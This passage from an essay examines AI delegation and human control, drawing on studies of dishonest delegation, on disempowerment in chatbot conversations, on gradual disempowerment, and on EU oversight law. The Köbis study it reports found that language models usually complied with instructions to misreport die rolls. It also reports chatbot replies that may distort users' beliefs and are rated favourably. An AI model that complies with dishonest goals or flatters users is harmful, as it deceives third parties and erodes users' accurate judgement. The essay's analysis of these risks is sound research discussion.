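Sheridan mostly imagined operators who gave up responsibility because they did not understand the machine or had got used to trusting it. In a 2025 Nature article, "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour", Nils Köbis and colleagues examined whether delegation makes it easier for people to get a machine to cheat for them.

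In one of their experiments, about 600 people were paid more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could easily gain by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the way they instructed it made a large difference to the rate of honesty.

Some participants wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a one. To cheat this way, they had to write down the lie, and about three-quarters stayed honest. Others only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. They could move the setting towards profit without mentioning a false report, and no more than about one in six stayed honest. The pattern was the same when people could choose whether to delegate.

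The participants who set a goal had as much control over the result as those who wrote rules, but could avoid stating what they wanted the machine to do. This is troubling for anyone who thinks people stay in charge by setting the goals. An agent that takes requests in ordinary language gives its users the same opportunity. For example, a landlord can tell an agent to "get the deposit dispute settled in my favour" without explicitly asking it to invent any damage.

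Köbis and colleagues also tested written instructions to language models and to human agents. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. The main difference was that the models usually complied, whereas human agents often refused to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat on that particular task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

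The sums were tiny, and lying to an experimenter about a die roll is not much like defrauding a tenant. The models are also old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about vague goals depends less on the model, because participants chose those goals before the machine did anything.

### Handing over personal decisions

People also let AI make decisions they could make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude model from a week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if that person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for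 disempowerment.

They used one AI model to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might leave someone with seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

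In the cases closest to delegation, Claude wrote complete scripts. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words with little or no change. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sheridan did not list this form of alienation, in which people feel separated from their own words. They may still accept responsibility, since someone can regret a message precisely because they know they sent it.

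Sharma and colleagues found signs in only 0.018 per cent of conversations that people had acted in ways that did not fit their values. They treat this as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. Their accuracy check is also fairly lenient. More than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" would count as agreeing.

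Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so training models only to please people in the moment could make the problem worse. Such potential also appeared to become more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues differ from Sheridan on deskilling. They consider the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars, disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

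### What people gain by delegating

The same argument supports a more hopeful view of agents. Most people have never had an assistant, and a dot gives them some of what an executive gets from a chief of staff. Few people would call an executive alienated because she doesn't book her own flights. The buyer of the discounted television might never have discovered the refund, so the dot would not be taking work away from her.

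Casey Newton of Platformer gave ordinary office work to his dot, an AI agent from OpenAI. It declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped fill out an insurance broker's document by finding the lease and researching city websites. Newton estimated that the agent did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*.

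This was one person's estimate after limited testing, and Newton knew his business well enough to spot a bad draft. Someone who uses an agent because she doesn't understand insurance has more to gain but is less able to check its work. But the fair comparison is often with no help at all. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, and a patient who would otherwise leave her acne untreated might reasonably accept a small risk of a wrong prescription.

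Agents could also give people more control over their working lives. A self-employed electrician who has an agent handle her invoices can spend more time on wiring, which she may regard as her real work. Sheridan's warnings apply more strongly if an employer has the agent draw up the wiring plans and leaves an electrician to do the invoices. As with numerical control in the 1980s, the effect depends a good deal on who chooses what to delegate.

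Businesses can limit these gains too. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that an individual may gain from every task she delegates while people as a whole lose influence. Their argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture has always needed people to make it and pass it on. This need gives people power even where they have no formal say. For instance, workers can strike, and a government that impoverishes its citizens loses tax revenue.

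If AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less. A company that kept human staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs, so good intentions might not stop the change. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to worry about unemployed voters. Losses in one area could also spread to others. For example, people with less economic power could find it harder to get laws passed protecting them.

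Any of this could happen even if no AI system rebelled, no single breakthrough set it off, and each agent did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could still be an existential catastrophe, because people might permanently lose the ability to steer their own societies.

*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but the people in them let the AI make the value judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

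*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a published reply, points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by bringing down governments or leading to strict limits on AI, and companies might have trouble selling their products to people without wages. But a disruption would not necessarily restore people's influence, since a government in a crisis might automate faster.

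People can also have influence when their labour isn't needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that retired people live in a society that still depends on people of working age. No society has yet tried to remain democratic without needing its citizens' labour, so neither side has much direct evidence. The claim that humanity could permanently lose control requires much stronger assumptions than the claim that workers could lose bargaining power.

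Sheridan feared a smaller-scale loss of control than *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. He wrote about operators who feel enslaved by a machine that sets the pace of their work, and managers who centralize control and take decisions away from people who still have jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the people affected might be comfortable and have no boss. Sheridan also assumed in 1991 that automation would never replace people. His preferred remedy, involving workers in decisions about new machines, would be much weaker in a company that didn't need their cooperation.

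### Human oversight as a legal duty

Lawmakers have generally tried to keep people in control by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

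Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to the two conditions Martin and colleagues set out in 1991.

Dots would often fall outside these rules. A dot that buys groceries is not high-risk, and the duties of organisations that use AI do not apply to people who use it privately. If a company had a dot rank job applicants, the rules could apply. The dot's activity view would then have to help a recruiter understand why one applicant ranked below another, as well as list what the dot had done.

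The EU has also postponed the rules. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but will now apply to some systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies may need the time to prepare, but many people will be using agents at work well before the rules apply.

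Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that such rules work. In "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, since they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use, and by shifting blame from the officials who adopted it and the company that built it to the person overseeing it.

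Article 14 addresses part of this objection by mentioning overreliance. But people who are aware of a bias can't necessarily resist it. A recruiter with 400 applications to process by Friday may know that she is relying on the ranking too much and still do it. Green's criticism applies even more strongly to OpenAI's terms, which make users responsible for oversight without requiring them to have any training.

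The objection is less convincing as a reason to give up human oversight. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer mistakes when they had to justify their decisions, so how well people oversee a machine depends partly on the conditions of the job. Oversight can also work well for slow decisions with a clear standard, such as whether a patient is allergic to a cream.

Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review its case. Utah's pilot could supply some of this evidence. The state could publish how often physicians rejected a prescription in the first stage, and add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue to see how many the physicians caught.
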